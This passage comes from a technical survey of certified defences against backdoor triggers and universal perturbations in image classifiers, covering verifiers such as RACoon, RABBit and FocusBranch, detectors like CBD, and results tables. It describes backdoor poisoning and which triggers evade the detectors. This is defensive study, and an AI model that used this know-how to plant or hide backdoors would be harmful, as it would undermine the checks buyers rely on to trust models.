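The difference shrinks slowly. Going from 1,000 units per layer to a million reduces (ln h)/√h from about 0.22 to 0.014. The constant is unspecified, so the formula cannot be used to calculate how wide a particular network has to be. The network must also start from suitably scaled random weights and train on the loss assumed in the theory. All the experiments by Gosch and colleagues used the infinite-width limit, so they certified the support vector machine and not a finite network.

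The probability comes from the random initial weights, so this guarantee does not depend on one chosen seed, whereas the interval methods' guarantees do. A defender who needs certainty can use the support vector machine itself to make predictions, since its certificate holds without any assumption about width.

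## Can a finished model be shown to have no working trigger?

Unlike the methods in the last three sections, a verifier can rule out some kinds of trigger using only a finished network's weights and some clean pictures. So far, these proofs work for small networks and for triggers that are very faint or confined to a few pixels. They also assume the attacker uses the same trigger for every picture.

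### Two pictures and one perturbation

Suppose an attacker chooses a number δ between −1 and 1. One picture has a margin of 0.5 + δ, and another has 0.5 − δ. Setting δ to −1 makes the model misclassify the first picture, and setting it to 1 makes the model misclassify the second, so sample-wise certified accuracy is 0%.

The margin 0.5 + δ is positive unless δ is −0.5 or less, and the margin 0.5 − δ is positive unless δ is 0.5 or more, so no single δ can make both margins zero or negative. Accuracy under a shared perturbation is therefore at least 50%.

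### Keeping the perturbation in the formula

Zeng and colleagues built the first certificate that uses this restriction. They start with the kind of linear relaxation that CROWN computes. For each picture xᵢ and each rival class j, it gives a bound

margin at xᵢ + δ ≥ aᵢⱼ · δ + bᵢⱼ,

which holds for every δ in the ball. The term aᵢⱼ · δ is a weighted sum of the pixel changes. An ordinary verifier would now put in the worst δ for that picture and reduce the bound to a single number. Zeng and colleagues leave δ in the formula and look for the one perturbation that makes the bounds fail on as many pictures as possible.

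They write this search as a mixed-integer program:

1. The perturbation δ has one variable per pixel, each between −ε and ε. Every picture's bounds use the same variables.
2. Each picture has a yes-or-no variable for every rival class. Exactly one of these is 1, and it marks the class with the lowest bound.
3. Each picture has one more yes-or-no variable, which is 1 if that lowest bound is positive, so that the prediction is provably correct under δ.
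4. The solver minimises the share of pictures that are provably correct.

With 100 pictures and ten classes, the program has 1,000 yes-or-no variables, however large the network is. An exact encoding of the network would need integer variables in proportion to its number of units. A larger network's linear bounds still take longer to compute and are usually looser. The solver finds the exact minimum for the bounds it receives, so any slack in the result comes from the bounds.

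### From a sample to new pictures

The program covers only the pictures in it, but Zeng and colleagues prove a theorem that extends the result to new ones. Suppose that the defender draws n pictures at random and the solver returns a certified share c. With probability at least 1 − ξ, the network's accuracy on all pictures from the same source is then at least c − t under every perturbation in the ball, where t solves

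(1 + 4t) ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) ln(1/ξ).

For 90% confidence, t is about 0.115 with 100 pictures and 0.035 with 1,000.

Although the attacker can choose from infinitely many perturbations, the proof only has to consider δ*, the one that lowers accuracy most over the whole population. Because δ* does not depend on the sample, a standard inequality shows that the certified share of the sample under δ* rarely exceeds the population's share by more than t. The solver minimises over all perturbations, including δ*, so c is at most the sample's share under δ*. Subtracting t from c therefore gives a valid lower bound for the worst case.

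A larger sample also makes it harder to fit one perturbation to all the pictures. On one MNIST network at ε = 6/255, the program certified 78.7% of samples of 100 pictures, which guarantees only about 67% for new pictures. With 1,000 pictures, the guarantee was 84.7%.

### How much sharing helps

These are some of the certified accuracies that Zeng and colleagues report, averaged over three runs with 100 pictures each:

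| Network | Training | ε | Separate perturbations | Shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Conv-small | Ordinary | 8/255 | 52.3% | 63.3% |
| MNIST, Conv-4-layer | Ordinary | 4/255 | 93.3% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, Conv-4-layer | Ordinary | 8/255 | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| MNIST, Conv-4-layer | Adversarial | 32/255 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| MNIST, Conv-big | Ordinary | 8/255 | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-2B | Adversarial | 3/255 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
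| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B | Adversarial | 1/255 | 51.0% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B | Adversarial | 3/255 | 0% | 0% |

Sharing helps most when separate certificates cover about half of the pictures. At small ε, separate certificates already cover nearly all of the pictures. At large ε, the linear bounds can become so loose that a single δ makes the bounds negative for every picture, and the shared certificate fails too.

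A result of 0% therefore does not mean that a working trigger exists. Zeng and colleagues also trained one architecture in six ways and attacked each network with three methods for finding universal perturbations. At ε = 16/255, no attack lowered the ordinarily trained network's accuracy by more than 0.41 percentage points, yet its certified accuracy was 0.3%. Interval-based training, which keeps the bounds tight, raised the certified figure to 95.7%. At 80/255, the interval-trained network was the only one with a certified accuracy above zero, at 40.7%. One of the others lost just 1.5 points under attack. (The paper lists these networks as CIFAR-10 classifiers, but their clean accuracy of about 99% suggests that they were trained on digits.)

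### Faint triggers and bright patches

Zeng and colleagues also tested the certificate on backdoored networks. They poisoned 20% of the MNIST training images with a faint pattern that changed no pixel by more than 5/255. The poisoned network's certified accuracy fell sharply before ε reached 5/255, while that of a clean network with the same design fell much less. If the certificate is sound, the poisoned network's certified accuracy has to fall by that point, because the ball of allowed changes then contains the trigger.

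A high certified accuracy is thus useful to a buyer. Clean networks of this design had an average certified accuracy of 86.3% at 6/255, so no additive trigger of that size could have lowered their average accuracy on the tested pictures below that figure. A low certified accuracy is harder to interpret because either loose bounds or a backdoor can cause it. In the experiment, the drop was easy to recognise by comparison with a clean network, but a buyer usually doesn't have one.

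The certificate did not help with the BadNets patch, which changes its pixels by the full brightness range. Certified accuracy dropped to zero for both clean and poisoned networks long before ε was large enough to include the patch, and their curves looked the same.

Zeng and colleagues used the certificate against such patches, but their method requires the training data. They trained ten networks adversarially on the suspect dataset, fed them random noise and computed a certified accuracy for each label. The attacker's target label stood out, and more clearly when more of the data was poisoned. They suggest that adversarial training removes a network's reliance on weak features, which makes a strong trigger more prominent. The method tests a dataset empirically and doesn't prove anything about a finished model.

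### Training for shared perturbations

A supplier can also train a network to get better shared certificates. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, use the fact that a universal perturbation must fool at least two pictures. Their method, CITRUS, finds an adversarial perturbation for each picture in a training batch and adds it to all the other pictures in the batch. It then computes the interval loss on a small box around each result. A perturbation that fools only its own picture adds little to the loss, so training sacrifices less accuracy to remove it.

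| Dataset and ε | Best earlier method: clean / certified | CITRUS: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8% / 66.6% | 83.5% / 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.4% / 41.6% | 63.1% / 39.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 29.0% / 24.7% | 35.6% / 26.3% |

The main benefit is higher accuracy on clean pictures. When Xu and Singh also included each picture's own perturbation at 8/255, clean accuracy fell from 63.1% to 50.2% and certified accuracy barely changed. Universal adversarial training at the same limit gave 94–95% clean accuracy but at most 1.5% certified accuracy.

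Xu and Singh certified five pictures at a time, using a tighter verifier from *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024), which the next section covers, and averaged the results. The average is a valid guarantee for the whole test set, but it is pessimistic because it allows the attacker a new perturbation for each group of five.

Ordinary certified training has since nearly caught up with CITRUS at small ε. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Ladner and colleagues verified in 2026 has almost the same clean and certified accuracy as CITRUS at 2/255, and its sample-wise certificates are stronger.

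### A patch that fools five pictures at once

Pham and Sun's verifier covers the bright patches that fall outside a norm ball, because it limits the patch's size but allows its pixels to take any value. The buyer chooses a target label and a success rate θ, and the verifier tries to show that no patch produces that label on a fraction θ or more of the pictures.

If such a patch exists, it fools all of K randomly chosen pictures with probability at least θᴷ. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, this is about 0.59, so at least 59% of random sets of five must have a patch that fools all five pictures. If the verifier proves that far more than 41% of the sets have no such patch, a trigger with a 90% success rate is very unlikely to exist.

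The verifier checks a set of pictures as follows:

1. It picks a position for the patch. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 676 possible positions in an MNIST picture.
2. For each picture, it lets the nine covered pixels take any value, keeps the rest fixed and computes a linear relaxation of the network. This gives conditions that the patch must satisfy to produce the target label.
3. If no patch can satisfy the conditions for one of the pictures, the verifier rules out the position and skips the remaining pictures. A quick comparison of the highest possible target score with the lowest possible scores of the other classes is often enough.
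4. Otherwise, a solver looks for nine pixel values that satisfy the conditions for all the pictures.

The set is safe if the verifier rules out a working patch at every position. If the solver finds a patch, it may not actually work because the bounds are loose, so the verifier stamps it on the pictures and checks the labels. If the patch fails, an optimiser searches for one that works. Whenever the verifier finds a patch that fools the whole set, it measures the patch's success rate on the test pictures and returns UNSAFE if the rate is at least θ.

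The verifier can rule out a position with one resistant picture, so it does not have to count how many pictures resist. The program of Zeng and colleagues needs integer variables because it must count them.

### How many sets are enough?

Pham and Sun use a sequential test, which draws new sets until the evidence is strong enough. It compares two hypotheses about the probability that a random set is safe: about 40%, which would allow a 90% trigger, and about 42%, which would rule one out. Each safe set lowers the odds of the 40% hypothesis by about 5%, and any other set raises them by about 3%. The verifier returns SAFE when the odds fall to 1 to 99 and UNKNOWN when they rise to 99 to 1.

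A SAFE verdict takes 95 safe sets in a row. In Pham and Sun's example, a digit classifier with three hidden layers of ten units, target label 0 took exactly 95 sets. Label 2 took 188, so the verifier could not prove about 55 of those sets safe.

The chance of a wrong SAFE verdict is about 1%, but only for triggers that work on at least 90.3% of pictures. Between 90% and 90.3%, the two hypotheses are too close for the test to separate reliably. Only the choice of pictures is random, because the proof for each set covers every possible patch of the given size.

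Triggers that work less often are much harder to rule out. To rule out a trigger with an 80% success rate, the verifier needs at least 155 sets of pictures. A trigger that works half the time fools the model on all five pictures in a random set only 3% of the time, so the verifier would have to prove more than 97% of the sets safe. An attacker can therefore make a trigger harder to rule out by accepting a lower success rate.

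### Results on MNIST

Pham and Sun first checked 51 networks, all trained on clean data, using one fixed set of 100 pictures. They tried all ten target labels for each network, and the verifier proved 455 of the 510 cases safe, including every case for the six largest networks. One of those six had 1,024 units in each of its three hidden layers. The guarantee is weak, however, because it only rules out a patch that fools the network on all 100 pictures. To prove this, the verifier needs just one picture for each patch position on which no patch there can fool the network.

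They ran the full sequential test on six smaller networks, with 30 to 250 hidden units. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, it returned SAFE for all ten labels on three networks and for nine labels on a fourth. It took 32 minutes on the smallest of these and almost eight hours on the slowest, with ten processes in parallel. Increasing K to 10 or lowering θ to 0.8 usually led to more timeouts.

The verifier found working triggers in one clean network, where 3-by-3 patches that nobody had planted produced the labels 2 and 5 on at least 80% of pictures. Pham and Sun compare these patches to universal perturbations. A buyer would have the same reason to reject the network as if an attacker had put them there.

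Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks on poisoned data with a white 3-by-3 square as the trigger. The backdoor worked in 33 of them, and the search recovered the exact square in all 33, taking 50 seconds on average. The search was easy because they used only pictures on which the planted trigger was known to work.

The buyer has to choose the patch's shape in advance, but a square large enough to cover the real trigger also gives a valid proof. For a backdoor that affects only one class, the verifier can draw its pictures from that class. If the trigger covers the whole picture, too many pixels are free and the verifier will probably return UNKNOWN. When Wurm classified the worst-case difficulty of trigger detection in September 2026, the verification procedure he cited was still Pham and Sun's.

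### A detector with a guarantee

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) tests whether a network behaves like one with a backdoor, without searching for the trigger. The detector needs the network and a small set of clean images, and its threat model assumes the attacker has full control of training.

The detector takes one correctly classified picture from each class, makes 1,024 noisy copies of each, and records the share of copies that receive each label. It averages each label's share over the pictures and uses the largest average as the network's score. In a clean network with four classes, most noisy copies keep their labels, so the score is close to 25%. Suppose a backdoor gives the target label to 40% of the noisy copies of the other three pictures, while all copies of the target class's own picture keep that label. The target's average is then (3 × 40% + 100%)/4, or 55%.

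A backdoor can have this effect because a practical trigger still works when noise slightly distorts it. The network therefore outputs the target label in a region around every triggered picture. If the trigger is small, this region is close to the clean picture, and many noisy copies of the clean picture fall inside it.

To decide which scores are suspicious, the buyer trains up to 100 "shadow" networks of the same design as the inspected one on the clean pictures and computes their scores. The detector raises an alarm if the inspected network's score is higher than nearly all of theirs. It is certain to do so if the size of the trigger, in the Euclidean norm, is less than

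σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)).

Here σ is the noise level and s is the score at which the detector raises an alarm. For every triggered picture, at least a fraction π of the noisy copies get the target label, so a higher π means the trigger resists noise better. With σ = 1, s = 0.4 and π = 0.95, the detector catches every trigger smaller than about 1.9. The proof applies the randomised smoothing argument to the shift from the triggered picture back to the clean one.

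If the detector raises no alarm, the buyer knows that no trigger meets this condition on the chosen pictures, but a trigger that fails under noise could still exist. The guarantee cannot cover the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, because the detector is an efficient test and no efficient test can find them.

### False alarms and missed triggers

A detector that always raises an alarm would catch every backdoor, so Xiang and colleagues also bound the false-alarm rate. The buyer may discard the highest shadow scores as outliers, which makes the detector more sensitive. If the buyer discards 20% of them and sets the significance level at 5%, the false-alarm rate is at most about 24% when there are many shadow networks. The bound assumes that shadow networks tend to score higher than real clean networks because they have less training data. This was true on all four datasets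 tested.

The table shows the share of backdoored networks that the detector caught, with the share it was guaranteed to catch in brackets:

| Trigger | Traffic signs | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern, norm at most 0.75 | 100% (98%) | 100% (84%) | 98% (98%) | 72% (40%) |
| Chessboard pattern | 95% (85%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | – |
| Blended pattern | 95% (35%) | 90% (80%) | 60% (40%) | – |
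| BadNets square | 90% (15%) | 95% (65%) | 75% (25%) | – |

The figures for random patterns are the best results across all the noise levels tried, so they may be slightly optimistic. For the other triggers, Xiang and colleagues chose the noise level from the shadow networks, as a buyer would have to. The detector then wrongly flagged 25% of the clean CIFAR-10 networks and none of the clean networks for the other two datasets.

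The guarantees for BadNets squares are weak because the squares have a large norm. The detector also misses WaNet, an attack that warps each picture slightly, because noise disables the WaNet trigger. For the same reason, a majority vote over noisy copies of each input stopped most WaNet attacks without a clear loss of accuracy.

Xiang and colleagues hope that detection and certified training will eventually cover all attacks together. The training would stop triggers that are hard to learn, and the detector would catch those that a network learns well. Both this detector and RAB measure an attack by its norm, and many high-contrast patches are currently too large for either.

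### Checking single training examples

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, apply a similar idea to individual training examples. The method requires the suspect dataset, so it helps someone who trains a network but not someone who buys one. They briefly train a network on the data, add noise to each example three times and measure how much the class probabilities change. Triggers tend to survive noise, so an unusually small change suggests that the example is poisoned. They set the threshold using 100 clean examples.

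The theory limits false alarms to about 6% at the 5% level. Measured rates ranged from 1.2% to 31.2%, so the theory's assumption that clean training examples behave like the 100 reference examples must sometimes have failed. One likely cause is that the network has already fitted the training examples, which makes its predictions for them more stable.

The detection guarantee has a more serious problem. The method is guaranteed to catch any poisoned example whose trigger is large enough, given an upper limit on how much noise changes that example's probabilities. Lin and colleagues cannot measure this limit, so they use the detection threshold in its place. This assumes the example is stable enough to be caught, which the guarantee was supposed to prove.

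In practice, the method caught between 84.5% and 100% of examples with BadNets triggers of norm 0.8 or more. Lin and colleagues also tested an attacker who used smaller triggers and poisoned 10% of the data to compensate. On CIFAR-10, the method caught 99.7% of these examples when the classes were the same size, but only 46.5% when the largest class had 200 times as many examples as the smallest.

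## How far does branch-and-bound tighten backdoor certificates?

Across nine small image networks, a verifier that combines branch-and-bound with the shared-perturbation constraint certifies an average of 17 percentage points more images than the 2023 method of Zeng and colleagues. Branch-and-bound without this constraint achieves about three quarters of that gain. The networks had no planted backdoors, so the results measure robustness to shared perturbations in general.

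### Two sources of looseness

A certificate against a shared perturbation can be too low for two reasons. Relaxation error occurs when the linear relaxation underestimates an image's margin. Sharing error occurs when the verifier allows each image its own worst-case perturbation, although the attacker must use the same one for all of them.

Splitting on units, as α,β-CROWN does, reduces only the relaxation error. The mixed-integer program of Zeng and colleagues reduces the sharing error, because it applies the same δ to every image. But it does not tighten its linear bounds and never splits a unit. If the bounds are far below the real margins, the program will find a perturbation that seems to fool many images at once.

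RaVeN, a verifier from 2024, uses the shared perturbation to constrain deeper layers of the network. When an attacker adds the same δ to two pictures, the difference between the pictures stays the same, so the inputs to any first-layer unit differ by a known amount. RaVeN bounds the difference between the two runs at every later unit. For instance, if a ReLU has a negative input in both runs, it outputs zero both times, so the difference is zero. RaVeN is slow on large groups because it adds constraints at every layer for each pair of pictures, and five pictures form 10 pairs while 50 form 1,225.

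### A test for a common perturbation

RACoon, the verifier from *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, uses a simpler test. It computes a linear lower bound on the margin of each picture in a group, then takes a weighted average of the bounds. If some δ fooled every picture, none of the margins would be positive, so the average could not be positive. An average that stays positive for every δ in the ball therefore proves that no perturbation in the ball fools the whole group.

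The two pictures in the last section had margins of 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ, with δ between −1 and 1. With weights of ½ each, the weighted sum of the margins is 0.5 for every δ. Each picture has adversarial perturbations, but no single δ is adversarial for both.

For n pictures with bounds aᵢ · δ + bᵢ and weights λᵢ, the smallest value of the sum over a max-norm ball is

Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ − ε Σⱼ |Σᵢ λᵢaᵢⱼ|,

where j runs over the pixels. If one picture is vulnerable to a brighter pixel and another to a darker one, their coefficients have opposite signs and partly cancel. For a given set of linear bounds, the best weights always find a proof if those bounds allow one.

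RACoon also adjusts the slopes of the ReLU lower lines jointly for the whole group. Suppose one picture has a margin of ReLU(δ + 0.5) − 0.1 and another has 0.5 − δ, again with δ between −1 and 1. The first margin is positive unless δ is −0.4 or less, and the second is positive unless δ is 0.5 or more, so no δ fools both. α-CROWN, which tunes the slope for one picture alone, would set the ReLU's slope to 0 because this gives the highest minimum, −0.1. But the bound is then −0.1 everywhere, and at δ = 1 the bounds for both pictures are negative. A slope of 1 gives a bound of δ + 0.4, whose minimum is −0.6. This is much worse for the picture on its own, but the average of this bound and 0.5 − δ is 0.45 for every δ, which proves that at least one margin is always positive.

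The same thing happened in four experiments with real networks, each using a different network and a pair of images. Tuning the slopes jointly ruled out a common perturbation, but tuning them separately did not. Choosing the best weights for the separately tuned bounds did not help enough. In one case it raised the bound from −0.2 to −0.05, which is still negative.

A set of k pictures contains 2ᵏ − 1 groups, so RACoon cannot test them all. It sets aside the pictures it can certify individually, picks about ten of the remaining pictures that came closest to being certified, and tests small groups of those. It then passes all its linear bounds to a mixed-integer program like that of Zeng and colleagues.

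In tests on batches of 20 MNIST or 10 CIFAR-10 pictures, RACoon's largest gain over the 2023 method was on a CIFAR-10 network with interval-based training. Certified accuracy at 6/255 rose from 17% to 39%, and the computation took about seven seconds. Some of RACoon's gains probably come simply from tuning the slopes, which the 2023 method kept fixed.

### Splitting pictures together or separately

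*Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) adds branch-and-bound to RACoon's test. Its verifier, RABBit, runs two searches, one that splits several images together and one that splits them separately, because the two approaches have opposite weaknesses.

The joint search, called strong bounding, places copies of the network side by side, one for each picture in a group, and splits on units in any copy. In each resulting case, it handles the split conditions with multipliers, as β-CROWN does, and looks for slopes, multipliers and weights that make the weighted sum positive. The weights can differ from case to case. If the sum is positive in every case, no perturbation fools the whole group.

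Together, such proofs can give a certificate for a set of pictures even when each one has an adversarial example. If the joint search proves, for every pair among three pictures, that no single perturbation fools both, then any perturbation fools at most one of the three, and at least two count towards certified accuracy.

When the verifier splits a group of pictures together, every case combines one case from each picture. If it examines 1,000 cases for three pictures, each picture gets only about 10, since 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. Splitting the pictures separately gives each one about 333 cases for the same effort. In general, with m cases and n pictures, each picture gets m^(1/n) cases when the verifier splits the pictures together and m/n when it splits them separately.

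The separate search, or strong branching, uses this advantage, but the final mixed-integer program could not handle a different linear bound for each of several hundred cases. RABBit therefore takes the slopes of a few bounds per image from RACoon's joint tuning, keeps them fixed, and uses branch-and-bound only to raise each bound as far as possible.

In the one-pixel example from the section on single inputs, the margin was m(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), and the relaxation with α = 0.5 gave a lower bound of −0.15 + 0.25x. By splitting, the verifier can prove that m(x) − 0.25x is never less than 0.1. It can therefore raise the bound to 0.1 + 0.25x, which is still a single line but is 0.25 higher everywhere.

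RABBit first runs α-CROWN and RACoon. It then runs the separate search on the uncertified images that came closest to being certified, up to 10 for CIFAR-10 and 24 for MNIST, and spends the remaining time on the joint search. Each time the joint search proves that at least one image in a group stays correctly classified, RABBit adds that as a constraint to the mixed-integer program. The program computes the lowest accuracy that the bounds and constraints allow.

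### Results on 50 pictures at a time

Suresh and colleagues tested RABBit on nine networks with between 80,000 and 2.5 million parameters. Each test used 50 random pictures that the network classified correctly and allowed every verifier 50 minutes, or one minute per picture. The table shows the average certified accuracy over ten such tests. DiffAI and SABR are certified training methods, and CITRUS is Xu and Singh's method for shared perturbations.

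| Network and training | ε | α-CROWN | 2023 method | RACoon | α,β-CROWN | RABBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 small, ordinary | 1/255 | 45.4% | 45.4% | 45.4% | 62.2% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10 small, DiffAI | 5/255 | 49.6% | 50.4% | 51.6% | 53.8% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10 small, SABR | 2/255 | 75.8% | 76.8% | 78.2% | 79.4% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-10 small, CITRUS | 2/255 | 76.0% | 77.0% | 78.8% | 79.2% | 83.6% |
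| CIFAR-10 large, DiffAI | 2/255 | 51.8% | 53.2% | 54.8% | 61.2% | 63.0% |
| MNIST small, ordinary | 0.07 | 59.4% | 60.0% | 60.6% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| MNIST small, DiffAI | 0.13 | 57.0% | 57.2% | 58.4% | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| MNIST small, SABR | 0.15 | 38.0% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 50.4% | 63.4% |
| MNIST small, CITRUS | 0.15 | 41.6% | 41.6% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 74.6% |

On these networks, relaxation error matters more than sharing error. α-CROWN, which neither splits units nor uses the sharing, certifies 55.0% on average. Adding only the sharing, as RACoon does, raises this to 57.6%, while adding only splitting raises it to 68.8%. RABBit does both and reaches 73.2%.

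Requiring all pictures to share the same δ also helps more once the bounds are tight. RACoon gains 2.6 points over α-CROWN, and RABBit gains 4.4 over α,β-CROWN. A loose bound can be negative for nearly every δ, in which case this requirement rules out very little.

The relative gains from splitting and RABBit vary between networks. On the ordinary MNIST network, splitting adds 24.2 points to α-CROWN's result and RABBit adds only 1.2 more. On the three small CIFAR-10 networks with certified training, splitting adds 3.2 to 4.2 points and RABBit adds another 4.4 to 6.0. Certified training has already tightened the bounds of those networks, so more of the remaining error comes from ignoring the sharing.

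RABBit's largest lead over α,β-CROWN is 13 points, on the MNIST network with SABR training, but most of that gain is possible without analyzing images jointly. GCP-CROWN, which adds cutting planes to this kind of verifier to tighten the relaxation, treats each image separately and certifies 60.2% on the same network, 9.8 points more than α,β-CROWN. RABBit leads the best sample-wise verifier for each network by 0.6 to 4.8 points. Its two searches do not use cutting planes, so adding them might improve its results further.

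Suresh and colleagues could also include RaVeN when each test used only five images. RaVeN certified at most 3 points more than RACoon, so tracking differences through every layer gained little over joint tuning. RABBit certified 3 to 16 points more than RaVeN.

The percentages exclude pictures that the network misclassifies without any attack. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies only 62.9% of clean pictures correctly, so RABBit's 65.4% corresponds to about 41% of all pictures. The percentages also describe only the sampled pictures. If the ten groups of 50 are independent random samples, the theorem of Zeng and colleagues applies to all 500 pictures, with a correction of about 5 points at 90% confidence. The network would then still classify at least 60% of the pictures it normally gets right correctly under any shared perturbation of size 1/255. Computing that guarantee takes up to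 eight hours for a network with 80,000 parameters, and Suresh and colleagues write that their verifier does not scale to networks trained on ImageNet.

### Splitting on the difference between two runs

RABBit splits on the state of a single unit in one copy of the network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a verifier that builds on RaVeN and splits on the difference between two copies instead.

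Suppose a ReLU's input in one run exceeds its input in the other by d, where d lies between −1 and 1. Its outputs then differ by an amount between 0 and d. RaVeN's basic relaxation encloses these output differences between two straight lines. At d = 0, the lines allow differences from −0.5 to 0.5, although the true difference is zero. SABRE removes this error by treating d ≤ 0 and d ≥ 0 as separate cases. The output difference can still be uncertain after this split. When d is 1, for example, it is 0 if both inputs are negative and 1 if both are positive. SABRE is therefore incomplete, which means that giving it more time does not guarantee an answer.

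Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on global robustness, which requires that any two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere in a given region, produce nearly the same output. RaVeN settled 115 of their 817 problems. Of the remaining 702, SABRE settled 204, while two versions that split on individual units settled 93 and 98. The difference was largest on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, where SABRE settled 67 problems and neither of the other versions settled more than 12.

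On CIFAR-10, the two versions that split on individual units settled more problems than SABRE, 28 and 31 against 23. Their lead came from the smallest perturbations. At ε = 1/256, they settled 16 problems each and SABRE settled 5, while at 3/256 they settled 4 each and SABRE settled 8. Fukuda and colleagues conclude that splitting on differences works best when the differences can vary widely. They did not run RABBit itself, which verifies a different property, but used one of the two other versions to approximate its splitting rule.

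It is hard to predict from these results how well SABRE's approach would work for triggers. In global robustness, the two runs start from unknown inputs that are close together. With a shared trigger, they start from two known images that may look nothing alike, with the same unknown trigger added to both. The differences at the first layer are therefore fixed numbers, and splitting on them gains nothing. Deeper in the network the differences vary, so splitting on them might help.

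### Changes to a few pixels

All the verifiers above limit how much each pixel can change, which excludes bright patches. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the number of altered pixels and lets them take any value. An attacker who can alter five pixels of an MNIST image can choose from about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of pixels, so the verifier branches on which pixels change.

The verifier can easily find the worst attack on a linear lower bound by adding up the largest reductions that the allowed number of pixels can cause. Suppose the bound on a clean picture's margin is 8, an attacker may alter two of six pixels, and the pixels can reduce the bound by 5, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The worst pair reduces it by 9, so the bound becomes negative and the claim is undecided. FocusBranch then makes a separate case for each pixel that the attacker might alter. If the attacker alters one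 of the last four pixels, the total reduction is at most 1 + 5 = 6, so the claim holds. Splitting the other two cases again leaves only the pair with reductions of 5 and 4. The verifier has ruled out the other 14 pairs without checking most of them individually, and it passes the remaining pair to a mixed-integer solver.

In practice, the bounds also get tighter as the cases get narrower. FocusBranch can require a certain number of the altered pixels to come from a larger set, so one calculation covers many combinations. Before it starts, it runs a sample of cases and chooses the plan with the shortest predicted running time.

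Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, mostly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, usually with a time limit of 30 minutes per picture. They first ran an attack and removed every picture with a known adversarial example within the allowed perturbation. FocusBranch verified 2,799 of the 3,189 remaining claims. With five altered pixels, it verified 641 of 740, compared with 375 for the best earlier verifier. Its advantage was larger on fully connected networks (367 against 179) than on convolutional ones (274 against 196). On convolutional networks, it rarely used its new kind of split and gained mainly by processing many cases at once. The CIFAR-10 test used only ten pictures and three altered pixels, and FocusBranch verified four of the five eligible pictures.

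These certificates cover the single-pixel trigger from the BadNets experiments. However, they are sample-wise, so they allow the attacker to alter different pixels in each picture, and those pixels can be anywhere, whereas a patch covers adjacent ones. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 676 possible positions in an MNIST picture, but there are about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to choose nine pixels. A verifier for patches, such as Pham and Sun's, therefore has far fewer cases to consider. Their method also requires the same patch to work on every picture. FocusBranch uses neither restriction, and Deng and colleagues tested at most six pixels.

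### Looseness or real vulnerability?

A picture without a certificate may be vulnerable, or the verifier's bounds may be too loose. The tests by Deng and colleagues separate these two explanations fairly well. Eleven of their networks, tested with every limit from three to six pixels, made 1,058 correct classifications in total on clean pictures. These divide as follows:

| Pixels the attacker can alter | Proved robust | Adversarial example known before verification | Neither |
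|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 (89%) | 118 (11%) | 0 |
| 4 | 839 (79%) | 209 (20%) | 10 (1%) |
| 5 | 641 (61%) | 318 (30%) | 99 (9%) |
| 6 | 367 (35%) | 412 (39%) | 279 (26%) |

With three pixels, certified accuracy equals accuracy under attack, so all of the shortfall is real vulnerability. With six pixels, a quarter of the pictures have neither a proof nor a known attack, but known attacks still account for more of the shortfall than these undecided pictures do. These attacks are tailored to individual pictures, though. Altering five pixels can cause 318 pictures to be misclassified, but each may need a different change, so a single trigger might work on far fewer of them.

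The evidence for shared perturbations is less complete because Suresh and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack. On average, the 2023 method left 44% of the pictures uncertified, and RABBit certified 17 percentage points more than that method did. Since RABBit's certificates are valid, at least 17 of those 44 points were due to looseness in the 2023 method. The other 27 could be due to either looseness or vulnerability.

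Zeng and colleagues compared certificates with universal attacks on the six differently trained networks described in the last section. At ε = 16/255, the certificate and attack figures differed by about 3 points or less for the network with interval-based training, but by at least 68 points for the other five. Loose bounds probably explain most of these gaps, because they were computed without splitting, but the attacks may also have missed a better perturbation.

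A fairer test would optimise a universal perturbation for the same 50 pictures that RABBit checks. Every picture that the model misclassifies under the best perturbation would count as real vulnerability, and only the rest would be in doubt.

### Tests on backdoored networks

Zeng and colleagues' method is the only one in this section with experiments on poisoned data. They certified MNIST networks backdoored with a faint trigger or a bright patch, and used certificates for networks trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data to identify the attacker's target label. The main experiments with RACoon, RABBit, SABRE and FocusBranch used standard benchmark networks or networks with ordinary, adversarial or certified training.

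Branch-and-bound should make such experiments more informative. When ε equals the size of a planted trigger, a sound verifier cannot certify more accuracy than the backdoored network has on triggered pictures, however tight its bounds are. This limit does not apply to a clean network, so tighter bounds can raise its certified accuracy and make the difference between the two networks clearer. Tighter bounds could also help show why the certified accuracy of the network with the faint trigger fell sharply before ε reached the trigger's size. A weaker version of the trigger may already have worked, or poisoning may have made the network harder to verify.

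A verifier could also use the attacker's target label. The experiments with RACoon and RABBit count every kind of error. With ten classes, a perturbation that fools three pictures can give them 9³ = 729 combinations of wrong labels, too many to check for every group, so RACoon uses only some of them to tune its bounds. A backdoor with a single target label must produce the same wrong label on all three pictures. For each possible target, the verifier would need to check only one combination, and the certificate could be stronger because it would not have to rule out any other errors.

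## How can a certified system still fail?

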